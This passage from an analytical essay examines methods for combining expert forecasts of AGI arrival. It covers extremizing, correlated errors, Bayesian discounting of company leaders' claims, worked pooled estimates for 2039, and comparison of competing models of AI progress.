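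The same case is hard to make for AGI because most forecasters have seen the same public evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and all four happened. Squaring the odds would have made this shared error worse, lowering the superforecasters' 9.7% to 1.1% and the AI specialists' 24.6% to 9.6%.

There is also a problem with the phrase "away from 50%". Suppose two forecasters both start at 20%, and separate evidence raises each of them to 30%. Together, their evidence supports 42%, but squaring the odds of their 30% average gives 16%, which is further from the right answer than leaving it alone. The correct method pushes the pool away from wherever the forecasters started:

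new odds = starting odds × (pooled odds / starting odds)^a

Here a is the power. There is no agreed starting point for the probability of AGI by a given year, so nobody can say with confidence even which direction to adjust the forecast.

Extremizing a whole timeline leaves the median year unchanged and moves the other percentiles towards it. The conference authors' 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 would fall to about 1%, while the 50% date would still be 2047. The result would greatly overstate how certain the respondents were about 2047. Extremizing would make more sense for a small group with different knowledge, such as a chip analyst, a roboticist and an economist who had not seen each other's forecasts. Even then, the analyst would want evidence from past questions that the group's average was underconfident.

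### How many experts a crowd is worth

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The error of their average then has variance s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With m independent experts it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred colleagues at r = 0.5 count as 100 / 50.5, or about two.

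| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of r, the group is never worth more than 1/r independent experts, however many people join. Five people from different fields whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a hundred colleagues at 0.5, and they cost much less to survey.

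The r in the formula is the correlation between errors, not opinions, so people who disagree widely can still share a mistake. If everyone in a field has the same misconception, which typically throws dates off by ten years, and each person adds an independent error of about twenty years, the correlation is 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out the independent errors but not the shared one. Conference authors disagree by centuries about full automation, yet most of them badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Nobody can measure r for AGI dates, because that would require knowing the errors.

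Overlap between sources is easier to see. Benjamin Todd wrote both the 80,000 Hours review and the later ranking of forecasters, so citing them as separate authorities counts him twice. Eli Lifland was one of the leaders of Samotsvety, helped write *AI 2027* and co-wrote the November 2026 update that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so these three apparently separate sources for early dates share a contributor. Sarma and colleagues thank Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Ajeya Cotra for feedback on their review, but they also thank Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's first draft. The researchers checked it and noticed no systematic slant in the models' errors, but they acknowledge the models might share blind spots.

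Many forecasters also use the same measurements. LEAP asked its panellists about METR's time horizon, RAND's review relies on it, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace prompted the November update. If METR's tests exaggerate progress on real work, the forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

### Discounting an interested source

Under Bayes' rule, the weight to give a chief executive's forecast that AGI is coming soon depends on how much more likely the executive is to say so when it's true than when it isn't. This is better than simply believing the forecast or ignoring it because the company needs investors, as many people do.

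Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance before hearing from two executives. The first is an enthusiast, who would say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI were coming by 2035 and 70% of the time if it weren't. The second is more careful, with figures of 60% and 20%. After hearing "soon" from one of them, her new probability is:

- enthusiast: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 24%
- careful executive: (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

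The careful executive would have missed a real AGI 40% of the time, against 10% for the enthusiast, but good news from the executive is much stronger evidence. The executive is 3 times as likely to give good news when it is true as when it is false, while the enthusiast is only about 1.3 times as likely.

If the enthusiast changes his message and says that AGI is *not* coming soon, her probability falls from 20% to 8%, further than the 11% it would reach if the careful executive said the same. She would miss this evidence if she ignored sources with an obvious interest.

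She can undo the discount if she counts repeated opinions as independent ones. Ten enthusiasts who formed their views separately would raise her estimate from 20% to about 75%. If nine of them were repeating the first, her estimate should rise only to 24%. Real executives watch the same results and competitors, so the right figure is somewhere in between, and probably much nearer 24%.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to supply the percentages. A staff survey published by Anthropic shows how difficult that is. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs.

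An outsider can learn very little from the 91% if almost everyone who joins Anthropic would have agreed about the Nobel-level discovery even if AI were about to stall, but a lot if only half would have. Asking the same question every year would help to separate these cases, because a share that never falls, even after disappointing results, is mostly evidence about whom the company hires.

### A pooled forecast for 2039

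The methods can now be applied to a single question, the chance of AGI by 2039, with one figure from each of three groups:

- **Conference authors: 34%.** Sandkühler and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between these points rises by two points a year. The real curve passes 20% in 2031, and a line from there gives 35%, so the shortcut does little harm.
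- **LEAP's experts: 20%.** This is the unconditional figure, which allows for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.
- **Company leaders: 80%.** This number is made up. The leaders give dates without probabilities, and 80% is a guess at what someone who talks like Hassabis would say about 2039.

| Weighting | Authors | LEAP | Leaders | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
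| Equal by group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 45% | 44% |
| Half weight for leaders | 40% | 40% | 20% | 38% | 37% |
| No leaders | 50% | 50% | 0% | 27% | 26% |
| By headcount | 83.4% | 16.5% | 0.1% | 32% | 31% |

The choice of formula barely changes the answer here, because none of the three figures is close to 0% or 100%. But changing how we treat company leaders moves it from 27% to 45%.

Headcount weighting gives equal weight to each of the 1,714 authors whose HLMI answers went into the curve, the 339 experts in Murphy and colleagues' LEAP panel, and three leaders. This gives most of the weight to the survey that invited the most people. If AI Impacts had invited twice as many, its survey would have gained weight even if the extra answers added little information. Under the formula for correlated experts, with r = 0.1, the 1,714 authors count as 9.9 independent experts and LEAP's 339 as 9.7, so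 the two groups should get almost equal weight.

The made-up 80% is as questionable as the weights. Lowering it to 60% with equal weights gives 38%, the same result as keeping it at 80% and halving the leaders' weight. Some industry leaders would go higher than 80%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", soon after Greg Brockman made a similar remark. Counting the leaders as 100% would raise the equal-weight pool to 51%. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, so their claims can't simply be pooled with forecasts of HLMI.

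The authors' figure is also three years old, and AI Impacts' announcement of its 2024 survey gives no newer date. The table shows what three possible 50% dates would do to the linear pool, if the 10% date stayed at 2027:

| 50% date for HLMI | Authors' chance by 2039 | Equal by group | Half weight for leaders | No leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2047, as in 2023 | 34% | 45% | 38% | 27% |
| 2043 | 40% | 47% | 40% | 30% |
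| 2039 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 35% |

Even shifting the survey's forecast by eight years moves the equal-weight pool by only about five percentage points. Using a different survey question matters more. The same respondents gave full automation of labor about an 11% chance by 2039, and replacing 34% with that figure lowers the equal-weight pool from 45% to 37%.

The biggest flaw in this exercise, as that swap shows, is that the three groups forecast different things. HLMI includes physical work, LEAP's AGI doesn't, and the leaders mostly talk about cognition, so averaging their probabilities doesn't give the probability of any one of these events.

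A partial fix is to pick one target and convert the other forecasts to it. Anything that counts as HLMI should easily meet LEAP's criteria, so the authors' 34% is roughly a minimum for LEAP's version of AGI. If the authors would expect that version five years before HLMI, their figure for 2039 becomes 44%, and the equal-weight pool becomes 48%. The conversion also widens the gap between the two expert groups from 14 points to 24, and the group that answered more recently expects AGI later.

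### Which groups to trust

Two company leaders' past forecasts can show how the weightings behave, though not which is best. Hassabis expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by about mid-2026, while the surveys implied a 4% to 7% chance of this by September. He was nearly right, and the surveys weren't. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Suppose each leader meant an 80% chance, and both expert groups would have given Musk's prediction 2%.

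| Weighting | Millennium problem (happened) | Smarter than any human (didn't happen) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal by group | 30% | 28% | 0.28 |
| Half weight for leaders | 20% | 18% | 0.33 |
| Leaders only | 80% | 80% | 0.34 |
| No leaders | 6% | 2% | 0.45 |

Equal weights score best on average because they are neither the best nor the worst on either question. But all four weightings score worse than a forecast of 50% on both questions. Two questions picked for being dramatic are a poor test, and if the test had included three more failed predictions like Musk's, halving the leaders' weight would have scored best.

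Equal weighting by group means the analyst doesn't have to decide who is most reliable, which there is little good evidence to settle. It also stops a large survey from outweighing a small panel just because of its size. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the analyst defines a group. Giving LEAP's superforecasters a separate vote, at about 25% for 2039, lowers the pooled estimate from 45% to 40%. Counting Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as three groups because they run three companies instead raises it to 59%. Three of the five groups in the 80,000 Hours review consist of forecasters, so an equal vote there gives forecasters 60% of the weight.

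Counting investment as another forecast, at 80%, would raise the pooled estimate to about 54%. But this would largely count the leaders' views twice, and Sarma and colleagues note that firms may invest because they fear falling behind a rival, even if they doubt that AGI is near.

Deferring to forecasters with proven records protects readers from salesmanship and from experts whose probabilities have never been scored, but forecasters disagree widely about the date. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. A few months later, LEAP's superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047, even though Metaculus' definition includes robotics, which ought to make its date later. So readers still have to choose which forecasters to trust. People drawn to AI questions on a public site probably expect more from AI than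 superforecasters recruited for their work on geopolitics. The larger risk is that skill at short-term questions doesn't carry over to long-term ones, and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress even on short-term questions.

Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over 18 months in which nearly everyone else was too pessimistic, so a reader who ignored them would have been repeatedly surprised. But their advantage comes mostly from seeing the next models early, which helps them predict 2028 much more than 2039. Their forecasts should therefore get less weight for more distant dates. Deferring to them fully would also mean relying on a handful of people who share investors, suppliers and former colleagues.

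Giving industry leaders half the weight of each other group is a compromise that implies a specific judgment about their accuracy. If the three groups' errors are independent, this discount is best only when the variance of the leaders' errors is twice that of the others, which makes their typical error about 1.4 times as large. But LEAP recruits many of its experts from the same field that AI Impacts surveys, so those two groups' errors may be correlated. If that correlation is 0.6 and the leaders' errors are unrelated to the other groups', the same discount makes sense only if the leaders' typical error is 1.8 times as large. With the same correlations but equal accuracy across all three groups, the leaders should get 44% of the total weight, because the other two groups partly repeat each other. A heavy discount therefore needs evidence that the leaders are much less accurate, beyond the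 fact that they have a commercial interest.

An analyst should correct a known bias by adjusting the forecast, not by lowering its weight. If company leaders say 80% whenever the truth is nearer 50%, the analyst should change 80% to 50% and keep the weight, which gives an equal-weight pool of 35%. A lower weight is appropriate for sources whose errors are large and unpredictable. Company leaders may have both problems, in which case the analyst should correct the figure before deciding on the weight. Applying a large discount for each problem without checking whether they overlap can count the same error twice.

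### Comparing models of progress

Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers study the different ideas of technological change behind the forecasts rather than average them. They sort experts into three types. "Scaling maximalists", such as Amodei, expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning needs major new ideas first. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but expect the economy to change slowly, as it did with electricity, when factories took decades to become more productive.

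This approach is especially useful for detecting when experts agree for different reasons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the world and can't plan. In October 2024 he nevertheless said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. Five months later, Hassabis gave AGI five to ten years. Averaging the two forecasts would treat them as confirming each other. But if language models stopped improving, LeCun could keep his date, while someone who had reached the same date by extrapolating from language models would have to abandon it.

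Comparing models can also show where two groups disagree. Sacher and colleagues found that, among both Anthropic's staff and US workers, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in both groups. So the two groups seem to have similar ideas about what capable AI would do to jobs, but different ideas about how capable it will be. The economists who fit Sarma and colleagues' third type argue more about what happens after the technology arrives. Averaging two dates would hide where the disagreement lies.

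However, the types are too loose to produce a forecast on their own. Paradigm shift advocates expect AGI anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later, so almost any outcome would fit. Economic skepticism is about a different question, as the review points out, and offers no date for AGI. And anyone who needs a probability still has to decide how likely each model is to be right. If a scaling model implies a 75% chance of AGI by 2039, a model that requires new ideas implies 25%, and a planner finds them equally plausible, her estimate is 50%. This is still a linear pool, with weights on arguments instead of people.

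Those weights are easier to revise than weights on people, because the planner doesn't have to wait for another survey to learn whether researchers have changed their minds. If AI progress speeds up sharply, and this had a 30% chance under the scaling model and a 10% chance under the other, then by Bayes' rule she should put 75% of her weight on the scaling model. That raises the chance of AGI by 2039 to 62.5%.

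Something like this happened in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues compared METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, most of it due to AI, with the prediction in their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They found that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had previously put his 50% date for a superhuman AI researcher just before 2029. The whole team now expects one in 2027.

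Their forecast may well be wrong, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made errors. But readers can see which number led them to change it. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and a sceptic who prefers 1.3 can work out how the forecast would change. Readers can't make that kind of adjustment to a chief executive's "two to three years", or to the median of a survey whose respondents never explained their answers.

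An explicit model can be precise and wrong, and people who build one may become too attached to it. Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the influential models based on computing power, in which modest changes to one assumption can move the forecast date of AGI by decades. They propose agreeing in advance on events that should force a rethink. Two of their examples, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research, would each count against the assumptions behind late dates. They don't offer a matching event that would count against early dates, so a planner who wants a fair test would need to add one, such as two years in which the best models barely improve at open-ended work.
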